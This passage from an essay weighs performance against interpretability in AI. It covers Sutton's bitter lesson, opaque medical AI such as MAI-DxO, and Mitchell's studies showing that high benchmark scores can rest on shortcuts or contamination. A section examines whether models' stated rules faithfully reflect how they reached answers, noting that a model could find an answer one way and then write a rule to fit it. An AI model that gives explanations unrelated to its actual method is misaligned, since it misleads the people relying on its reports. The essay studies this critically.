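He described the same pattern in several fields. Researchers first try to give the machine their own knowledge of the subject. This helps right away and is satisfying, but the gains level off. Someone else then overtakes them by running a more general method, based on search or learning, on far more computing power. In 1997 a program beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to write down how strong players think. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition,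 statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, features that networks learned replaced features that people had designed.

The reason is the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation improves without a new idea, while a hand-written rule does not improve. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building human discoveries into AI systems. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he wrote.

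His lesson is a problem for anyone who wants readable models, because the parts of an AI system that people find easiest to read are usually the parts they wrote. Nguyen's history of the field supports this. People could trace exactly what the early rule-based programs did, but those programs performed poorly outside carefully controlled settings. Nguyen also explains why scaling has reduced the demand for explanations. Better performance used to require a better algorithm, and designing one took some understanding. Now a developer can often improve performance by adding data and computing power, and can forecast part of the gain, while a search for a good explanation may produce nothing.

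Sutton's essay is about how to build capable systems, though, and Mitchell mostly wants people to study existing ones. Researchers can find out what a network has learned without putting human knowledge into it. The lesson counts most against replacing networks with inherently interpretable models, but that objection depends on such models being weaker, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes.

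The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that the successful systems still involved human ingenuity, such as in the design of the image-recognition networks' structure. The areas in Sutton's history also have unusually clear measures of success. A chess program wins or loses, and a person can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. More computation makes a system better at whatever developers measure, so it helps less when the measure leaves out something that people care about.

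LeCun shares Sutton's preference for learning over hand-written knowledge, but he does not think that training language models on more and more questions will cover everything. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that experts can supply good answers to common questions, but there is always a long tail of others, and having experts answer those becomes ridiculously expensive. On those questions, a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". LeCun spent years defending neural networks against demands for more theory, yet his description is very close to what Mitchell means by jagged intelligence.

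### The surgeon who cannot explain

In 2020 Hinton asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. Banning it would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients, and it is hard to see how an explanation could make up for that loss for those ten people.

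Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, made a more general argument in a 2019 article in Science, *In Defense of the Black Box*. She thought opaque models were justified when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results, and when they help people decide what to investigate next. Hinton had the second condition in mind. The third is easy to defend, because a scientist who follows up a model's suggestion will test it anyway.

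LeCun has a real example of his own. He says that automatic emergency braking systems in cars, all of which use the type of neural network he helped to develop, have reduced frontal collisions by 40%. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, adds that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually come to trust the device. (Somebody does know how a pacemaker works, of course, even if the patient does not.)

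Hinton's choice is easy because he tells the reader the cure rates. In practice, people have to find out whether the 90% applies to them. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients have a common form of the cancer and 100 have a rare one. The AI surgeon cures 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, for a total of 855 + 45 = 900 cures, or 90%. The human cures 80% of each group. A patient with the rare form should choose the human. If the hospital knew where the AI fails, it could send all such patients to the human and cure 855 + 80 = 935 in every 1,000, or 35 more than the AI alone. The hospital might learn this from a large trial without examining how the AI works, but only if somebody thought to analyze the two groups separately.

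Shen accepts that an average is not enough and tries to say exactly what would be. People should first write down a "trust contract", which states the cases the model will face, the measures that matter, and what counts as success. They then estimate

P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

Here f is the model, D is the range of cases, and T is the set of measures. S equals 1 if the model meets the standard and 0 otherwise. B is all the evidence about the model's behaviour, which may include test results and mathematical proofs. For Hinton's surgeon, D could be next year's cancer patients at one hospital, T the proportion cured, and the standard a cure rate of at least 90% for each form of the disease. Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.

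This works best for a model that people can easily run thousands of times, such as one that reads stored scans. A hospital cannot test a surgeon as freely, because each test is an operation on a patient. The contract also has to cover everything that matters. Shen concedes that interpretability can help when the contract leaves something out, and that it can reduce the amount of data people need, but warns that a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

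Scientists face a related choice when a model predicts well but adds nothing to their understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* suggests that the public would accept such a model. The two main American science agencies together receive more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts agency, and taxpayers presumably do not pay this so that scientists can enjoy understanding things. If a model's predictions lead to treatments for seizures, few patients will mind that it explained nothing.

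But The Transmitter also describes an experiment that shows what can go wrong. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. When the researchers then trained it further to work out the forces between the bodies, its answers were nonsense and implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. The model had apparently learned a patchwork of rules that fitted the orbits. Someone could safely use it to predict where a planet would be next, within the range of the training data, but would be making a serious mistake if they assumed that such good predictions must rest on the law of gravity and used the model to plan a rocket flight.

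### Medicine's older black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019, using real examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. London thought patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. He concluded that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

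Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) wrote *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* partly to answer that charge. They also report evidence for London's view, including two citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings. They accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque AI altogether. But they object that a diagnostic model advises a doctor rather than treating patients, so whether patients benefit depends on what the doctor does with the advice.

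A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose doctors working alone are right 70% of the time. An opaque model is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If they follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong, they are right 80% of the time. A readable model is right 85% of the time, and doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten. They are then right 83.5% of the time, so patients do better with the less accurate model.

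Hatherley and colleagues have some evidence that doctors might behave like this. In studies of "algorithm aversion", people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well. Experts in the subject and people who perceive the algorithm as opaque are especially likely to do so. Doctors also vary in what they want from a model. In one set of interviews, some pathologists wanted the most accurate model possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas to examine. One pathologist in the second group said the model did not have to be very accurate.

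A supporter of London could answer that if doctors reject good advice out of prejudice, the remedy is to change the doctors. Hatherley and colleagues reply that designers have to build for doctors as they are. They also think doctors' preference can be justified, because an unexplained answer gives a doctor who disagrees with it little basis for assessing it. Some post hoc methods highlight the parts of a breast scan that influenced the model, but this does not tell the doctor why those parts indicate a high risk. Still, their case rests on studies of how people respond to algorithms rather than on comparisons of the health of patients whose doctors used the two kinds of model.

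Holding medical AI to the same standard as drugs would require more evidence than developers usually collect. Cho based his version of the comparison on drug trials, which measure what happens to patients. Developers of medical AI more often measure the accuracy of the diagnosis, and Hatherley and colleagues found little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefit patients. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. London and his critics agree on more than the word "lethal" suggests, since he objects to a blanket preference for simple models and they object to one for accurate models. They disagree mainly about who has to produce the evidence.

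### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO provides striking recent evidence for the performance side. The system gathers the facts of a case in stages. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and physical examination, then orders tests, considers the results, and orders more if necessary. It revises its list of possible diagnoses as it goes. A component called the orchestrator runs this process by having AI models play a panel of clinical experts.

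In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported early results in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the comparison group was only 21 generalists, who could not use textbooks or consult colleagues as doctors normally can.

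The version published in Science on 22 October 2026 partly met this objection. Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and 박 (2026) gives the main figures in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 of the journal's hardest cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for generalist physicians without reference materials and 36% for those who could use textbooks and search the internet. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft also estimated that, by avoiding unnecessary tests, the system cut the cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of what existing systems spend.

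References therefore narrowed the gap on the hardest cases from 61 percentage points to 47, which is still very large. Some of the remaining gap may reflect who the system was compared with. 박 reports the criticism that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison in this respect, and the system led by 33 points on those.

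The simulation also left out much of medical work. The cases were already written up, so neither the system nor the physicians had to notice that a patient was hiding something or describing a symptom badly. A journal case has a diagnosis that somebody eventually found, but many real patients have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a doctor who looks for rare diseases in all of them will order tests that do harm. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to investigate the system's use with real patients.

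Other evidence suggests that AI's advantage in diagnosis is not limited to simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School. The article describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse after starting to recover. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The AI model picked up a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suggested that lupus had inflamed the heart.

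Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists, which Mitchell cites, is a reason not to infer too much from such results. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scan to order, so a system could read images better than they do without replacing them. For the same reason, MAI-DxO's scores are good evidence that it can solve diagnostic puzzles but poor evidence about how many doctors a hospital will need.

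### Checking the answer instead of the method

For some tasks, people do not need to trust the model, because they can check each answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right, no matter who or what produced the answer.

Computer-checked proofs are the strongest example. A person or an AI model writes every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program, the checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. People have to trust the checker, which is short enough for experts to examine closely, but they can accept the theorem without understanding the model.

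The checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Software specifications have the same problem. If a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of conditions for a good medical consultation.

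In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that a system can check its own work if it produces programs or mathematical proofs, but that more often a person has to judge whether an answer was good. Nguyen makes a similar point about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee that a system meets a requirement. Researchers have used it to show that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer, and that some systems controlled by a network will stay within safe limits. These methods are difficult to apply to the largest networks and generally need a precise statement of what counts as correct.

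A weather forecast is easy to check the next day, but many important tasks allow only a late or partial check. A hospital may learn within weeks whether a diagnosis was right, but that may be too late for the patient. A bank learns after several years which borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses good applicants can therefore look excellent in the bank's records. Even after the event, people may not agree on what the right advice about a career or a foreign policy would have been.

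How far checking can replace understanding therefore depends on the task. It can replace it almost completely for a theorem, and largely for a program that has good tests and runs where it can do no damage. Checking is least useful for a system that acts on its own, because actions that cannot be undone have to be checked beforehand. Nguyen thinks that benchmark scores may be enough to guide progress towards more general AI, but not to keep highly capable systems from causing catastrophic harm. Preventing that harm requires knowing whether a system would pursue the same objectives in conditions it never met in training, which cannot be established by checking its past answers.

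Checkable tasks are also especially well suited to training, because a program can reward every correct answer. This may be one reason models are so strong in mathematics and programming. If so, their success there is a poor guide to how well they do on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

### What happens if one developer waits

The argument from competition applies even if understanding is valuable. Two companies could each study a new model for six months before releasing it. If both wait, neither gains an advantage, but if only one waits, the other gains customers and six months of revenue, which it can spend on its next model. Each company therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both waited. Governments reason the same way about rival countries.

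A company that cares about safety can make a less selfish version of this argument. If it falls behind, the most capable models will come from developers who care less, and its caution will protect only the few people who still use its products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long justified its work on powerful AI in roughly this way.

Both versions concern a developer who waits alone, so neither shows that it would be bad for everyone to wait. The argument also depends on how long the study takes and how close the nearest rival is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that democratic countries with a clear lead in AI could use part of that lead to make their models interpretable. Some work on understanding models doesn't put a company behind its rivals, because it improves the product. Rahimi and Recht wanted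 explanations partly so that more people could build good models, and a developer who finds out why a model fails can often fix it. Competition mainly discourages research that would delay a release without improving sales.

Drug companies face a similar temptation to skip expensive trials. The law removes much of it by requiring trials from all of them, so a careful company does not lose its market to a careless one. AI developers who try to agree on something similar among themselves face a possible conflict with competition law. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a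 narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. A legal requirement on every developer would avoid the problem within one country, but developers elsewhere could still go ahead unless their governments adopted similar rules.

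## What Mitchell's experiments show about high test scores

People who deploy a model because it tests well are assuming that its results will carry over to the intended work. This assumption can fail if the model reaches the right answers by a method that works on the test but not elsewhere, and Mitchell's experiments examine this possibility. She and her colleagues mostly use puzzles made of letters, digits and coloured grids. Such experiments can show that a high score doesn't establish what a model has learned, but they are only indirect evidence of how well models work in hospitals or law offices.

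### Six principles and a horse

Mitchell sets out her method in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as six principles:

1. *Watch for your own habit of seeing human traits in other things.* A monkey that looks as if it is smiling is terrified.
2. *Doubt every explanation, including your own,* and design control experiments that could rule it out.
3. *Vary the test items* in ways that should not matter to a system with the ability in question.
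4. *Be curious about the mechanism* behind a score.
5. *Separate performance from competence.* Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the underlying ability. Babies under nine months do not search for a hidden toy, but they may know it is still there and be unable to coordinate the search.
6. *Analyse the errors,* and take negative results seriously.

The case of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, shows why Mitchell emphasizes control experiments. Investigators before Pfungst suspected that Hans's trainer was signalling to him, so as a control they tested him with the trainer away. Hans still answered correctly. This counted against a hoax, but it could not distinguish a horse who calculated from one who read the questioner's face. Pfungst distinguished the two by using questioners who did not know the answer. When he asked questions himself, he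 could not suppress his own signals even when he tried.

Suppose Hans would get 90% of ordinary questions right whether he calculated or read faces. A thousand ordinary questions, even harder ones, would then give no reason to prefer either explanation. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, a calculating horse should still get 90%, but a face-reading horse might get only 10%. A wrong answer is then nine times as likely from the face-reader, and three in a row are 729 times as likely. Mitchell complains that most benchmarks contain only ordinary questions.

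### Rulers, leaked questions and small kiwis

A network that classified photographs of skin lesions had a similar problem. In 2018 researchers at Stanford reported that their network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so in the researchers' photographs, lesions shown with a ruler were more likely to be cancerous.

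If 80 of 100 malignant lesions and 10 of 100 harmless ones were photographed beside a ruler, a program that labels a lesion malignant only when there is a ruler in the photograph would get 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 right, or 85%. It would do just as well on new photographs from the same clinics, but it would miss every cancer in phone pictures that patients took without rulers. The Stanford network presumably used much more than rulers, but its accuracy on photographs from the same collection could not show how much it relied on them.

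Language models can also do well on a test because its questions were in their training data. This is called data contamination, and Mitchell thinks it happens rather often. A model may also piece together an answer from similar questions it was trained on, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually test for both by changing the questions.

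In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned existing school arithmetic problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite the results in *PotARCin* as evidence that models were brittle under small variations. The Apple researchers also added details that looked relevant but were not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such details lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by up to about 65%.

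This suggests that the models had learned to turn each phrase into an operation without checking whether the phrase was relevant. But pupils also learn that school problems rarely contain useless facts, and some might subtract the five kiwis too. The result would be more informative if it were compared with people's scores on the same problems, a comparison Mitchell's own studies usually include.

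### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, which uses strings of letters, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. A model might manage this without any general grasp of analogy, because the internet is full of text in alphabetical order. Hodel and West therefore gave GPT-3 problems in a scrambled alphabet (*Response*, 2023), and Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger and more systematic study (*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024).

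Lewis and Mitchell discuss an item that uses Hodel and West's alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what should p d i c change to? In this alphabet n comes straight after t, so the change replaces the last letter with the one that follows it. Since s follows c, the answer is p d i s. A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would replace c with d and answer p d i d. One who took the example literally, as "make the last letter n", would answer p d i n. The literal rule also fits the example, but it is less abstract than the one the puzzle is meant to test.

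Lewis and Mitchell made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others out of symbols such as % and &. They gave 263 people 14 problems each online and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse in the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. This contrast was weaker on problems that required a further step, such as carrying a change over from letters to numbers, and people had a clear advantage only on the easy problems. On the hardest ones, people got 26% right and GPT-4 20%.

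They also altered two other kinds of problem from the 2023 study. In the first, the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. The blank had always been at the bottom right, and moving it cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 or to people. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which of these harmless changes GPT-4 would handle well. In the second, the solver chooses which of two stories is more like a given one. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 given stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People got 78% either way. Eighteen stories are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

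Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out that t is the 9th letter and n the 10th, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters, it did about as well as people on 120 problems. In effect, they used Mitchell's fifth principle against her, arguing that GPT-4 could reason by analogy but that an unrelated weakness in counting had hidden this.

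Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody has to number the letters to see that n follows t. Their data support this. When they asked GPT-4 which letter came next in a scrambled alphabet, it was always right, so it had the information needed for the item above. But the experiment with code is still evidence that GPT-4 could find and use the rule with some help. The code helped less with repairing or sorting a sequence, where numbering the letters is not enough.

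Later models have made this dispute largely out of date. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled problems to five recent models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, got 99% right when the puzzles used neighbouring letters and 97% when they used letters two places apart. GLM-5.3, also a 2026 model, got 59% and 30%. People in the earlier study got 51.5% on the wider spacing. Kimi-K3 got 85% on the wider spacing overall, but only 48% on the problems that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

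The best of these models therefore no longer show the old failure, but others released at about the same time still do. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, and the problems have been public for years, so contamination could have raised some scores. A new alphabet would be a better test and takes only seconds to make.

### The rule behind the right answer

Mitchell's group has done its most detailed work with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles similar to ARC but simpler. Each puzzle concerns one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that GPT-4 did much worse than people. Two years later OpenAI's o3 had closed the gap, at least in accuracy, and the group wanted to know whether o3 was solving the puzzles as their designers intended.

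Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 items. Mitchell lists this paper and *PotARCin* among those due to appear at NeurIPS 2026. The models received each grid either as an image or as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. They had to return the finished grid and a rule, in ordinary language, explaining the change. The researchers compared these rules with rules people had written in an earlier study, and sorted them into three classes. An *intended* rule used the concept the puzzle was about, an *unintended* rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule did not fit them.

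In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the numbers were only a code for the colours, and nobody looking at the coloured picture could have used them.

In another puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works, because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. It fails if the shape on top is a thin L. An L five cells high and five wide fills 9 of the 25 cells in its rectangle, or 36%. If it hides 5 cells of a solid five-by-five square beneath it, the square still fills 80%, so the rule picks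 the L.

The table gives the main results from Beger and colleagues for models that could also run Python code. People saw only images.

| Solver | Correct grids, from digits | Correct grids, from images | Intended rule, among correct grids* |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| People | n/a | 73% | 91.1% of the rules that could be classified |

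*For the models, when they worked from digits.

Mitchell summarises this as about 70% for models against 90% for people. The figure for people is less certain, because it leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the figure would be 74%, only slightly above o3's. But it seems more likely that many of them understood the puzzle and wrote carelessly. Classifying the rules also took some judgement. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

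People's rules mentioned shapes and objects more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers. This is partly to be expected, because people saw pictures and the models saw digits. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits. They reply that others had cited high scores on the digit format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, which is a fair reply to those claims.

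On images, by contrast, accuracy alone would understate the models' ability to reason. o3's stated rule was the intended one for 40% of the items, but its grid was correct for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often produced the right rule but then got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place.

### Whether the stated rules can be trusted

In 2023 Mitchell warned that a model's explanations may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. She trusts the rules the models stated for ConceptARC more because they nearly always matched the models' grids, even when the grids were wrong. When the models worked from digits, the rules matched 98% of the time for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92% for Claude. If a model states an odd rule and then makes exactly the mistake that rule would produce, it is reasonable to think the rule played some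 part.

That evidence comes mainly from the wrong grids. When a grid is correct, the intended rule and an unintended one would usually both produce it, so we can't tell from the grid which rule the model used. The comparison between 70% and 90% covers only correct grids, so it depends on models describing their methods as faithfully when they are right as they seem to when they are wrong. Models also reason before they write down either the rule or the grid, so a model could find the answer one way and then write a rule to fit it. The kind of rule also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 items three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only a little over half of the items.

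Changing the digits avoids this problem because it does not rely on the model's own reports. Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a later model, on the original ARC puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. The model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC, it fell from about 23% to 15% on average.

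The symbols carry the same information as the digits, so some of the original score must have depended on the format. Beger and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles written in digits. Symbols may also be harder for a language model to handle for reasons unrelated to ARC. Shuffling the digits among themselves would test more directly whether the model relied on their order.

### The reply that these failures belong to older models

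Many of the results above come from models that few people still use. A supporter of the performance side could argue that Mitchell finds a weakness, developers release a better model, and the weakness goes away. The letter-string results fit this pattern well, at least for GPT-5.4. If failures reliably disappear, people might do better to wait for the next model than to study the current one.

PotARCin partly answers this, since Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models from 2026. They used the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC, on which the best models are now very accurate. Besides producing the finished grid, a model had to do five other things with the same rule: write it as a program, judge which of five new examples obeyed it, invent a valid example, repair a spoiled one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and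 Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 47%, 58% and 38%.

Much of this drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The models did better than this calculation predicts. More importantly, the additional tests changed the ranking, which shows that the usual score can favor a model with a weaker grasp of the rules. Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests nearly twice as often (39% against 21%).

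The researchers also looked at puzzles for which a model had written a program that produced the right grid for every original example. Their counts imply that the models then failed to invent a valid example of the same rule 16% of the time, and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the failure rates were about 40% and 30%, though these rest on only 128 programs. One would normally expect a person who can state a simple rule precisely to be able to give an example of it, but the team gave the five tests only to models.

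All five models did much worse on the new puzzles. They produced between 17% and 64% of the grids and passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of the puzzles. The new puzzles were probably harder, but familiarity may also have helped with the old ones, since developers have reportedly trained some models on them. The team mostly used low reasoning settings. Higher settings might have raised the scores, since Claude passed all five tests on 38% of the old puzzles with its thinking budget and 22% without it.

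Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of Mitchell's co-authors, generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles with ten test grids each for *ConceptARC at Scale*. They tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would complete only about 1% of the puzzles, so the models do seem to have mastered some rules and not others. The researchers also found that puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations inside the models even when their rules differed a great deal. They take this as a sign of stable abstractions, although people had organised the puzzles around different concepts.

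The reply about older models is therefore right about many particular failures, but it does not justify taking a 2026 model's high score at face value. Mitchell's side also has a weakness, because researchers who design tests to expose failures will usually find some, and the failure rate on such tests does not show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. AI models have also solved long-standing problems in mathematics, so results on a puzzle about coloured squares do not show that they cannot reason abstractly.

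### ARC-AGI scores through November 2026

The official ARC scores have risen faster than almost anyone expected. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported in their paper *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on that benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes those results in his November 2026 post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

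ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Mowshowitz's post gave two ARC Prize scores for GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. No model had reached 100% before. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to another Mowshowitz post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

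A setup here is the software between the model and the game. It gives the model what is on the screen, sends the model's moves to the game, and may control how much of the model's earlier reasoning remains available to it. The gap of almost 30 points shows that the score depends on both the model and this software. A company that uses the same model in its own software may get either of these results or a different one.

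How to interpret the gap depends on what the adaptation supplied. If it only let the model keep its notes from one move to the next, the standard score understated the model's competence, much as the image format did in ConceptARC. If it included hints about how such games tend to work, the 100% is partly the engineers' achievement. The two scores do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at these games than Claude Fable 5.2, which led by almost nine points on the setup they shared. A fair comparison of their best scores would need a setup adapted for Claude as well.

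Even a perfect score does not show how the model won, and it leaves no mistakes to analyse. To find the limits of GPT-6.2 Astra's understanding of these games, researchers would have to alter them, for example by changing the colours or swapping the controls halfway through, and test people on the same altered games.

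## How far behaviour can be predicted without knowing the mechanism

Pfungst could predict when Clever Hans would fail without examining the horse's brain. If people can do the same for AI models, the performance side has a strong reply to Mitchell, because a hospital that knows where a model fails can avoid using it on those cases, even without knowing how it works. Developers can already forecast a model's average loss quite well, but users need to know which tasks it can do and which cases it will get wrong, and these are harder to forecast.

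### Forecasting the loss

The most widely used scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The researchers trained many models and chose the five constants that best fit the measured losses. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) gives them as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,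 α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 1.91. Training the second model takes about 100 times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to N × D. The second model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15%, compared with about 12% for the first.

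The law's formula seems to carry over to new conditions better than its constants do. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which produce text by a different method. It recommends training them on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the 2022 constants imply, with a correspondingly smaller model.

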